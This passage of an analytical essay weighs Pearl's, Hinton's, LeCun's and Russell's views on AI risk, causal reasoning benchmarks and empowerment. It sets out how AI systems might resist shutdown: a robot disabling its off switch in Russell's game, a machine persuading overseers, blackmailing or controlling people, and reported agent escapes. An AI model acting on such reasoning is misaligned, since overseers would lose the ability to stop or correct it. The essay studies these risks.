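Hinton bases his claim about understanding on how neural networks learn. In his example, a network decides whether a picture contains a bird. The first layer of artificial neurons registers how bright each pixel is. Neurons in the next layer respond to short edges, where a bright patch meets a dark one, and neurons above those respond to edges that meet in a point, which might be a beak. Engineers could set the connections by hand, but they let the network learn them from data. Hinton thinks the brain builds up its concepts in a similar way, so he sees no extra ingredient that people have and the network lacks.

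Pearl could answer that a beak detector only registers correlations. A network might learn that rain and wet grass go together without learning that hosing the lawn won't bring rain. Hinton's example doesn't address this objection, but it also doesn't rule out a network learning the direction of causes from training data that contain that information, and Pearl has accepted that text does contain it.

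Hinton also thinks a language model can improve without new text. If it reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, something is wrong, and training can use the contradiction as a signal. He compares this with mathematics, where an AI can make conjectures, test them and learn from its failures. On the day he spoke, an AI had just proved a result of the mathematician Paul Erdős by using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply.

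Making beliefs consistent works less well outside mathematics, because it can't replace an experiment. In 1980 a language model could have made its beliefs about ulcers perfectly consistent and still blamed stress. But if it had read about John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who had treated ulcer patients with antibiotics since the late 1950s, it might have noticed that his results, which people had ignored, didn't fit the usual explanation.

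If Hinton is right, people have much less time than Pearl suggests. Hinton used to think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was ten or twenty years away. In an interview for the American television program *Firing Line*, he says it may come within a few years, partly because AI now speeds up research on AI (观察者网, *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多*, 2026, in Chinese translation). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is similarly worried, and spoke in a Toronto lecture of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026).

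Hinton agrees with Pearl that people are making a new species and won't stay in control of it, but his explanation doesn't depend on Pearl's example of the baby in the crib. He says companies train their systems to be very clever and fixated on reward. According to Fortune (2025), he also expects a superintelligent machine to have a strong desire to survive and gain more control. He thinks an off switch wouldn't help because a machine much better than people at persuasion would talk whoever controls the switch out of using it.

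Hinton's proposed solution is to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He says a mother with her baby is the only case he knows of a more intelligent being under the sway of a less intelligent one. Unlike Pearl, who compares the machine to a baby in a crib, Hinton gives humans that role: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies."

Under Hinton's plan, people would be safe without being in charge, much as they would be under the benevolent robot god that Pearl imagined. Machines would care for people as a mother cares for her baby, who can get her out of bed at three in the morning but doesn't decide where the family lives. Hinton accepts that people would lack control. He wants machines that people would be willing to share the planet with, and complains that hardly anyone is researching how to make them care. Pearl's account of compassion doesn't explain how to do that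 either.

Unlike Pearl, Hinton gives probabilities. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, chief of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that the figure was "not grounded on science", which is close to Pearl's complaint about such numbers. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Pearl could accept this argument for caution without accepting the number.

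### LeCun: curiosity without a wish for power

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He now runs AMI Labs, a company trying to build something other than a language model. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, so he accepts the first step of Pearl's argument.

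He also accepts much of the second. He thinks a machine needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action the machine might take. "You can think of it as a causal model," he says. With such a model, a machine can simulate different sequences of actions and choose one that leads to its goal. A pure language model doesn't search for a good answer like this. Developers train it on common questions, and it can look stupid when asked an uncommon one.

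LeCun and Pearl differ about what the model should contain. LeCun wants a machine to learn for itself a simplified description of the world that leaves out whatever it can't predict, because nobody can predict everything. The machine then makes its predictions in terms of that description. To predict the pressure of a gas, for example, it needs the temperature but not the position of every molecule.

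This is enough for many questions about interventions, but it may cause trouble with counterfactuals. In the firing squad, nobody could have predicted rifleman A's nerves, so a machine might leave them out. It could still learn that 40% of prisoners live if someone ties A's hands in advance. But it couldn't work out the 6.25% chance that this dead prisoner would have lived, because that depends on how likely it is that A fired from nerves. A machine like this might plan very well and still have little capacity for regret in Pearl's sense, and he bases his case for free will on that capacity.

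LeCun's account of curiosity challenges Pearl more directly. Pearl thinks a baby's curiosity is really a wish to control its surroundings, whereas in LeCun's account the baby only wants to know what will happen. LeCun describes babies of about eight months who throw their toys off a high chair and watch them fall. A helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall as they have learned to expect. In LeCun's view, a machine is curious if it can tell which actions have results it can't reliably predict, tries those actions, and corrects its model. Once it can predict an action's result, it has no reason to keep trying it.

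That would remove the motive for taking over the world, but not every danger. LeCun says living things are much harder to predict than objects, so a machine that looks for uncertain results would find people more interesting than toys. It might blackmail someone to see what happens, though it wouldn't do so to gain power.

Harris suggested that LeCun might hold the view that machines can't form goals nobody anticipated, but LeCun has said something slightly different. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate came from evolution and that intelligence doesn't produce it. Human behavior gives this some support, since the cleverest scientists at a university seldom want to run it. But they will still fight for money and laboratory space for their work.

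LeCun's other safeguard is to give a machine guardrails, which are limits that engineers build into its objective and that it can't unlearn. A kitchen robot might search for the fastest way to make dinner but reject any plan that brings a knife within a meter of a person. But its search will also cover plans that obey this limit in ways the engineers didn't intend. The robot could set off the fire alarm to empty the kitchen, then chop at full speed. Engineers could add a rule about alarms, but only if they anticipated the problem.

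LeCun expects people to stay in charge of AI. He compares a scientist using AI to an adviser with doctoral students, who may be cleverer than the adviser, and says that "we will still be their boss". He notes that students, unlike AI, eventually become independent. But he also says that researchers make breakthroughs when their managers give them a lot of freedom. If the same is true of machines, laboratories may discover more by supervising their machines less.

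In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton regards such escapes as a warning, while LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they were "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". LeCun may be right that the escapes could have been prevented. But if agents can break into another company while doing what people asked, obedience isn't much of a safeguard, which is Russell's starting point.

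### Russell: a machine that wants to keep its off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) cite, in *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2015 article about LeCun's views for the claim that an AI has no reason to resist an off switch unless someone programs it to preserve itself. They reply that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch even if it has no fear of death, curiosity or sense of free will, because otherwise someone might stop it before it has fetched the coffee.

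Russell therefore thinks the danger comes from a fixed objective that people specified wrongly, not from a machine's restlessness, as Pearl assumes. He also disagrees with Pearl about whether anyone can imagine a safe design. He proposes a machine that aims at what people want while remaining uncertain what that is, and the paper uses a simple game to show why such a machine might not disable its off switch.

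Suppose a household robot is considering clearing out its owner's garage. It estimates a 70% chance that the boxes are junk, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to her, and a 30% chance that they contain her late father's letters, in which case clearing them is worth −15. The robot can disable its off switch and go ahead, tell her its plan and let her stop it, or switch itself off.

| Robot's choice | Junk (70%) | Letters (30%) | Average value to the owner |
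|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | +10 | −15 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 |
| Let her decide | +10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the owner knows what is in the boxes, she stops the robot only when it would destroy the letters. Letting her decide is worth 4.5 more on average than going ahead, because it avoids a 30% chance of losing 15. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, so it has a reason to keep her switch working.

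A robot with a fixed objective reasons differently. If its makers told it that an empty garage is always worth +10, and it expects the owner to stop it 30% of the time when asked, then going ahead is worth 10 and asking is worth only 7. The robot therefore has a reason to get around the switch and take some control, even though nobody designed it to want control.

The result depends on several assumptions:

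- The robot's goal really is what the owner wants.
- It thinks there is a real chance that its plan is bad for her.
- Her decision reflects what is good for her.
- Asking her costs nothing.
- The robot can't find out what she wants in any other way.

The owner doesn't have to be perfect. If she makes the right decision with probability *r*, whatever is in the boxes, letting her decide is worth 7*r* − 4.5(1 − *r*), which is more than 2.5 as long as *r* is above about 61%. But if she lets the robot continue 70% of the time at random, letting her decide is worth only 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75. A machine that treats its user as just another environment, as Pearl expects, would have to discover that her answers contain information about its own goal. Otherwise it would treat her veto as an interruption unrelated to whether continuing was the right decision.

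The robot's incentive to ask also shrinks as it learns. Once it is 98% sure that the boxes are junk, going ahead is worth 9.5, and it should ask only if the owner is right more than about 97% of the time. Not asking can be sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a toddler a big red off switch. But a very capable machine might come to trust any human's judgment as little as a toddler's.

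Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because then it wouldn't know which plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, so the method may reduce usefulness most in the machines that most need it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and describes the specific patterns assumed in the original paper as typically unrealistic. The basic logic still holds, but a designer would need to know what mistakes people actually make.

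### Could the new species get past Russell's design?

Pearl told the Making Sense podcast that he saw no impediment to the new species bypassing "those guidelines". The word "guidelines" describes LeCun's guardrails better than Russell's design. A machine bypasses a guideline to pursue a goal that the guideline forbids, but the robot in the game gains nothing by getting past its owner. Pearl can be right about that robot only if at least one of the game's assumptions fails.

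His own argument suggests how the last one might. In the game, the robot can learn what the owner wants only by asking her. A robot that explores could open the boxes itself and clear the garage only if they hold no letters. That is worth 7, the same as asking. If she sometimes makes mistakes, looking is worth more than asking, so the robot would do better to disable the switch first and then look. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Pearl's playful machine could therefore get out of human control without any wish to dominate people.

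The assumption about people's decisions could also fail, because a machine as fast as the one Pearl imagines might reasonably doubt its owner's judgment. Hinton's point about persuasion matters mainly if the robot wants something other than what is best for its owner, since otherwise it has no reason to talk her into a mistake.

In these cases people would lose control, but the machine would still be trying to help them. The blackmailing robot could arise only if the first assumption failed and the machine's goal was not what people want. The robot might never have had that goal, if Hinton is right that training produces machines fixated on reward. Or it might try out a different goal and enjoy it, as Pearl suggested to Mackenzie. Russell's game takes the goal as given, so it can't rule out either possibility. But it does show that Pearl's worst scenario requires more than a clever and curious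 machine.

### Two questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether current systems already reason about causes and whether exploring makes a machine seek control.

| | Do current systems reason about causes? | Does exploring make a machine seek control? |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Language models only summarize people's causal models | Yes |
| Hinton | They understand much as people do | It will seek control anyway, to reach its goals |
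| LeCun | Language models alone don't | No |
| Russell | His argument doesn't depend on this | A fixed wrong objective is enough |

If current systems do reason about causes, Pearl loses his main reason for thinking that the dangerous machines are still some way off. He expects them to be dangerous mainly because he thinks exploring leads to control-seeking. Even if he is wrong about that, Russell's coffee robot would still have an incentive to disable its off switch.

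## Whether current AI systems already reason about causes

If current AI systems already reason about causes, they could become the machines Pearl fears without anyone adding a causal model. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind imply that a sufficiently capable machine must have learned a model of its world, even if nobody built one in. Tests of existing systems give mixed results, which depend heavily on whether the system has to answer a question about causes or find the causes itself.

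### What a gardener's choices reveal

Suppose a gardener decides each evening whether to cover her seedlings. She loses 1 if she covers them and 4 if frost hits them uncovered, so she should cover them whenever the chance of frost is above one in four. Her neighbor knows nothing about the weather, but can ask what she would do in imaginary situations.

In one of them, a machine clears the sky with probability *m*, and otherwise a heater rules out frost. If the gardener starts covering her seedlings at *m* = 0.5, she is treating the chance of frost under a cleared sky as 50%, because she covers them when the overall chance of frost reaches 25%. In another, a machine fills the sky with clouds with probability *m*, and otherwise a freezer guarantees frost. If she stops covering the seedlings once *m* passes 5/6, she is treating the chance of frost under clouds as 10%. The neighbor now has two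 values of P(y | do(x)) and knows, without the gardener saying so, that clouds help prevent frost.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that this kind of questioning works for almost all decision problems that meet their conditions. If an agent always makes the best choice when something in its environment changes, its choices reveal the complete causal diagram of everything that affects the outcome it is optimizing, including all the probabilities. If its results are slightly below the best possible, its choices reveal an approximate diagram, which may leave out weak causes.

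Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what works, so to make good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same would need a similar causal model.

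The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that its decision doesn't affect the environment, just as covering seedlings doesn't affect the weather. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory. The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned only part of the diagram.

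### Goals with many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that pursues many goals in one environment instead of coping with changes to it. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. Each goal has up to *n* steps, such as fetching a tool, opening a door and then finding an engineer. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

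Their proof extracts a model of the environment by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might have to push a sticky door 50 times. Before it starts, it must commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A competent robot will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is low and "at most *k*" when *k* is high. If it switches when *k* reaches 35, its choices imply that a push opens the door about 70% of the time.

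For an event with a true probability of P, the error in the extracted model is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, this limit is about 10 percentage points for a robot that can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 3 points for one that can handle 501. But for an event that happens once in 1,000 times, the limit at 51 steps is nearly seven times the event's probability, so the robot may never have learned that it can happen.

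Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not learn such a model. They tested their method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment.

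Pursuing many goals in one environment takes less causal knowledge than coping with changes to that environment. A robot that opens a valve may see the air pressure and the barometer needle fall together, and it can use this pattern without knowing which one moves the other. If somebody jammed the needle, the robot would need to know that the pressure moves the needle.

### Does anyone have to add the model?

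Richens and Everitt cite Pearl's claim that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning, and their theorem supports it. But the theorem holds regardless of how an agent is designed and trained. A language model trained to be good enough at enough different tasks will therefore have learned a causal model, even if no one built in Pearl's calculus.

The theorems assume an agent that already performs well. They don't show that any particular system does, or that more training will get it there. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent still can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine that model, which is the limit that the causal hierarchy theorem sets.

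The theorems also don't show that an agent uses the model it contains. A railway timetable contains the average speeds of the trains, but someone still has to calculate them. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's behavior encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

The most important limit for Pearl's purposes is that both theorems cover interventions but not counterfactuals. Suppose the gardener's machine cleared the sky last night and there was a frost. She knows that the chance of frost is 50% under a cleared sky and 10% under clouds. The chance that clouds would have prevented last night's frost could still be anything from 80% to 100%, depending on how many of the nights that would freeze under clouds would also freeze under a clear sky. An agent could satisfy both theorems and still be unable to narrow that range. Pearl bases his case for free will on counterfactuals,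 so he can accept the theorems and still maintain that his machine needs something more.

### Parrots and placeholders

In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models did very well on tests of causal reasoning, while Zečević and colleagues called the models "causal parrots" that recite what people have written. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 real policy questions and concluded that the models can use causal knowledge but fail when the right answer goes against intuition.

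The CLadder test, also from 2023, calculated its answers from invented causal diagrams, which made it harder for models to recite memorized answers. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that seventeen language models, including GPT-4, scored near chance on another test of pure causal inference in 2024.

Researchers can test whether a model is reasoning about causes or repeating what it has read by changing the names in a question and leaving everything else alone. *Caliper* (2026) gives an example in which 59% of the patients assigned a drug took it and 29% had freckles. Among the other patients, 18% took it and 30% had freckles. When asked whether taking the drug would increase the chance of freckles, Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, correctly answered no, with 99.5% confidence. After the researchers replaced the names with X₁, X₂ and X₃ but kept the numbers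 the same, it answered yes, with 53% confidence. Its first answer had therefore probably relied on knowing that drugs don't usually cause freckles.

A model that makes this mistake may still have worked out part of the answer. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) trained several small models further on pairs of original and renamed questions until they answered both versions the same way. Yu then copied the models' internal activity as they answered one version into the other, and the answer carried over too. Yu concludes that the models had much of the relevant information all along but failed to read it out correctly when the names were unfamiliar. The method worked better for some models and tasks than others.

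Richens and Everitt describe similar evidence from the board game Othello. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model to predict legal moves from records of games, and found that it had formed an internal picture of the board. When they changed a piece in that picture, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even if the position couldn't occur in a real game. A model that only repeated its training data wouldn't be able to do this, though the rules of Othello are much simpler than those of medicine.

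Larger models also do worse on higher levels of Pearl's ladder than on lower ones. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages, after discarding causes and effects that language models could connect without reading the passage. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, identified the cause of an event 93% of the time, predicted the result of a new action 82% of the time, and answered 72% of the counterfactual questions correctly. In one counterfactual question, a blocked artery damages a patient's heart over four hours without treatment, and the model has to infer that earlier detection would have reduced the damage.

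Pearl would expect this order of scores, but the questions at the lowest level here are about what a passage describes as the cause of something, whereas Pearl's lowest level covers only which things tend to occur together. The scores also don't show why the counterfactual questions were harder. Li and colleagues found that at higher levels the models more often gave answers that the passage didn't support, which may be a fault in reading rather than in causal reasoning.

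### Raw data with a story

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) comes closer to meeting Pearl's demand for raw data. Its program generates a causal model, a table of data from that model and a story to match. In one case, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation, which increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose, but the data don't include it. An AI agent gets the story and the table and answers questions from all three levels of the ladder. It can write and run programs but has no Internet access.

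Some of the questions cannot be answered from the data given. In the irrigation example, estimating the average effect of irrigation requires a further assumption, such as that irrigation does the same amount of damage in every field. This is true even though the subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate regardless of their soil, which seems to make up for the missing information. An agent that recognizes this should decline to give a number.

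GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, got 96% of the right-or-wrong questions correct on an exam designed to resemble real research, and 90% on a harder one. The older GPT-5.5 got 81% and 69%. Changing the stories and the names of the variables made little difference to the answers. So the weakness that *Caliper* found in a small model doesn't seem to be a permanent feature of language models.

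The most common reasoning mistake was to claim that the data could answer a question when they couldn't, usually because of something like the irrigation subsidy. Some agents answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. They were also overconfident about numbers. When the true value lay outside the range an agent gave, the range was usually centered in the right place but too narrow.

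These results count against Pearl's view that engineers must add a calculus of interventions. GPT-6 Astra can apparently do the reasoning and write the programs itself, whether or not it learned the calculus from textbooks. But the story describes what affects what, and every agent in the study extracted the causal diagram almost perfectly. In Pearl's terms, the agents were working from a human scientist's model. The exam tests whether a machine can use such a model, not whether it can discover one.

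### Discovery by experiment

Pearl's test requires a machine to find causes from data and experiments without relying on articles. A fair way to apply that condition is to use a device that has just been invented, because neither a language model nor a scientist can have read an article about it.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) used a device of this kind in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. Some of four objects were "nexioms", an invented word, and could switch on a machine. Under an "or" rule any nexiom was enough, while under an "and" rule the machine needed all of them. People and language models chose which objects to put on the machine, saw whether it came on, and stopped when they thought they knew which of 32 possible explanations was right.

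| | Fully correct under the "or" rule | Fully correct under the "and" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 therefore did better than the average adult. In the "and" cases it got right, it needed about 10 tests, while successful adults needed about 11. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally remained below the top people under the "and" rule, but they chose those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy.

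The study supports Pearl's emphasis on playing with things, at least for people. Under the "and" rule, 69% of the adults who did their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests and 12% of those who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests.

AI systems look less capable in a larger test. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centers, in which something has gone wrong. An agent gets 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. It can choose from about 25 controls. The researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little. They counted a run as a success only if the repair worked and the agent correctly explained the causes.

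GPT-6 Astra succeeded 43% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never succeeded, though it was among the best at answering causal questions that the researchers had already formulated for it, which suggests that working out which question to ask is a separate skill.

How often the agents found a working repair, with or without the explanation, depended very much on what was wrong:

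| What was wrong | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Only one setting could reach the hidden cause | 65% | 83% |
| Past records pointed in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% |
| Two controls worked mainly in combination | 3% | 61% |
| Two separate causes each needed a repair | 2% | 6% |
| A treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, and there was a second cause | 0% | 6% |

The third row resembles Pearl's complaint that a program that has tried A and B separately can't predict what they will do together. GPT-6 Astra often found the right combination, but it could do so either by predicting the effects of combinations or by trying them. It nearly always failed when a problem had two separate causes. An agent that repairs one cause sees some improvement and may stop looking for the other.

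A short program with no language model also found a working repair 51% of the time, compared with about 53% for GPT-6 Astra. It ranked the controls by how strongly they were correlated with the output, then tested the most promising ones. An agent can therefore often repair a system by trial and error without understanding it, so a working repair is weak evidence of a causal model. The explanations are better evidence, but only 55% of the working repairs that the language models tried came with a correct explanation.

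### An unfamiliar game

Progress has been faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out what each action does and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

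The two setups differ mostly in memory. The adapted one keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in their production systems, where agents normally had to rely on their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history of its experiments, its success rate was 56%, compared with 41% in one set of runs without that history. The higher scores seem the fairer measure of what these systems can do, since scientists also work with records of their earlier experiments.

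ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only summarize what people have already discovered. The small number of actions matters because Pearl could otherwise say that the machine tried everything until something worked. But the effects of actions can be much easier to learn in a game than in a hospital. If the same move in the same position always has the same effect, as in Pearl's deterministic playground, one trial is enough to learn it. ARC Prize itself warns that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system has general intelligence.

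### What children can do

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist who co-wrote the nexiom study, thinks children still do something that AI can't. She argues this in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, 2026) through stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem is a clay figure that comes to life and gets out of control. Gopnik told the John Templeton Foundation that this is "not the story that actually captures what the current systems are doing."

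She thinks the folk tale of stone soup fits language models better. A traveler offers to make soup from a stone, then persuades the villagers to add carrots, onions and meat. Anyone who credits the stone for the soup overlooks what the villagers contributed. Pearl makes much the same point when he describes language models as summaries of models that people have built.

Children, by contrast, can find out things that nobody has told them. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) describes experiments with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when a child puts certain blocks on it. The machine and the word "blicket" are both new to the children, so what they have learned from other people is of little use. Preschool children can work out which blocks are blickets and whether the machine needs one block or a combination. When the evidence is ambiguous, they are often better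 than adults at recognizing when it needs a combination.

The nexiom machine is a blicket detector under another name, and GPT-5's scores on it weaken Gopnik's case. She could reply that the new name doesn't disguise the device well enough. Psychologists have published studies of blicket detectors since 2000, and GPT-5's training data probably included many of them, including explanations of how people go wrong with "and" rules, which no four-year-old has read. The study also didn't include children, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would outperform them.

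ARC-AGI-3 is harder for Gopnik to explain away, because its games are meant to be unfamiliar in more than name. Her remaining comparison is mainly about how a learner gets started. A child learns to experiment from a few years of handling things and talking to a few people, whereas a language model needs more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. This difference is important for understanding children but matters less for Pearl's warning, because needing more text to learn how to discover causes doesn't make a machine safer once it can.

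### What would settle the question

Researchers could test Pearl's claim that engineers must add a causal model by comparing a language model with and without one. Both versions would get the same fresh set of broken systems like those in *ACED* and a full record of their experiments. One version would also get a program that stores an explicit causal diagram and carries out Pearl's calculus. Chen and colleagues tested a standard causal-discovery program, which found working repairs 46% of the time without any language model, but they didn't compare the two versions.

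Repairs alone wouldn't be enough, since the short program that followed correlations did almost as well as the best agent. The machine should also have to predict the effects of combinations it hasn't tried and answer questions about single cases, such as whether a particular plant that died would have lived with less water. The researchers would know the right answers because they wrote the hidden model. If the experiments allow several answers, the machine should give the range, as the gardener should for last night's frost.

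If the language model did nearly all of this correctly on its own, including the systems with two separate causes, Pearl would be wrong that anyone has to add a causal model. If it kept failing despite further training, while the version with the program succeeded, he would be right. A real discovery would be even more persuasive. The machine would have to identify a cause no scientist had suspected, as Marshall and Warren did with ulcers, and choose the experiment that showed it. Its makers would have to publish everything it had read and every instruction people gave it, and a laboratory with no stake in the result would have to repeat the experiment.

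## Whether a machine that explores will try to control people

A machine could pass every test of causal discovery and still have no wish to control anyone. In Pearl's crib argument, that wish comes from curiosity. He argues that a robot as restless as a baby won't settle until it controls its surroundings, including the people in them. He told The Peterman Post that such a robot would need an "illusion of empowerment". Empowerment is also a technical term for a quantity researchers can calculate, so they can work out when an agent that wanted it would gain by controlling people.

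### Control measured in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it as

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is what it observes afterwards, and I is the number of bits of information that one carries about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. The definition uses Pearl's notion of intervention, P(s | do(a)), so it counts the effects of actions on observations and not mere correlations between them. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about.

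Suppose a robot stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a caretaker locks two of the doors, its empowerment falls to 1 bit, so it would gain a bit by getting them unlocked. If the caretaker neither locks nor opens any doors, the robot gains nothing by getting rid of him. If he opens four more rooms whenever it asks, its empowerment rises to 3 bits, and it would lose a bit by driving him away.

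People can also reduce a robot's empowerment without blocking anything. Suppose the robot can ask the caretaker to turn on a lamp, which otherwise stays off. If he always does it, the request gives the robot 1 bit of empowerment. If he does it half the time, at random, the robot gets only 0.32 bits, because a dark lamp could mean either that it didn't ask or that he ignored the request. The robot would gain 0.68 bits by making him reliable. His unreliability resembles the complaint Pearl imagines, that people "seem to work outside my control". Blackmail would make the caretaker more reliable, but paying him might too, and the robot would gain the same number of bits.

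Anyone who can switch the robot off can reduce its empowerment to zero. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death, and point out that an agent that maximizes empowerment will therefore avoid dying.

But much depends on what the agent can observe. In one of the early examples, an agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but can't perceive it, the box makes no difference to its empowerment. If it can both push and perceive the box, its empowerment is higher near the box. A box too heavy to move only gets in the agent's way. An agent that could perceive only the temperature of a warehouse would likewise have no reason to seek out the people working there, unless they changed the temperature, for example by repeatedly opening the doors.

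Great power can also remove the incentive. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent that plans 100 steps ahead can reach every square from wherever it is, so it gains nothing by moving. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". A machine that people couldn't obstruct at all might likewise gain little from controlling them. This is a problem for Pearl, because the danger he describes depends on the machine being far more powerful than people. He could reply that the machine would first go through a stage when people could still stop it.

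### Wanting to know and wanting control

Pearl sees a baby's curiosity as a wish for control, but AI researchers usually treat the two as separate drives. They make an agent curious by rewarding it for novelty, surprise or learning. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment, a drive to have control over one's surroundings, isn't designed to make an agent explore. An agent that knows little about its surroundings but already has plenty of control over them has no reason to find out more.

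An agent rewarded for learning would stop asking the caretaker to turn on the lamp once it had learned that he does so half the time and that nothing predicts when. An agent rewarded for empowerment would still have a reason to get him to do it every time.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares information-seeking and empowerment in simulated agents and finds that the two drives complement each other. In the simpler of its two kinds of agent, mixing them gave a better balance between exploration and safety. Builders might give an agent both drives because they work well together, without intending to make it want control over people.

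Pearl also has some support from psychology, where Gopnik and others have used empowerment to explain how children explore. If babies are driven by a mixture of curiosity and a wish for control, a faithful copy of a baby would include that wish. But an engineer doesn't have to make a faithful copy, and the curiosity LeCun describes aims only at prediction.

The obvious test would be to put curious machines among people and watch what they do. The closest study is *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023), which places a simulated infant in a room with two balls and a simulated caregiver. The infant's reward resembles curiosity. The caregiver waits for the infant to point at something and then responds. When the caregiver's behavior depended more closely on the infant's, the infant learned to make better predictions about difficult situations involving the caregiver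 and the balls.

This supports Pearl's view that a curious machine would learn about people much as it learns about toys. But the caregiver follows a fixed script and can't resent being used, so the study can't show whether the infant would dominate a person who resisted. No published experiment appears to have tested Pearl's central prediction by placing a curiosity-driven agent among real people and measuring whether it tries to control them.

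### What agents do when they seek empowerment

Researchers have tested empowerment itself more thoroughly, though not with people. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose only goal was empowerment. One part of their method learns skills whose results are easy to tell apart, and the number of such skills available in a situation gives a rough estimate of empowerment. The other part steers the agent towards situations where that estimate is high.

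In Crafter, a simplified survival game like Minecraft, the agent gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it built a shelter out of plants and tables when enemies appeared at night. It also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. It typically unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without outside rewards. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make the more complex items.

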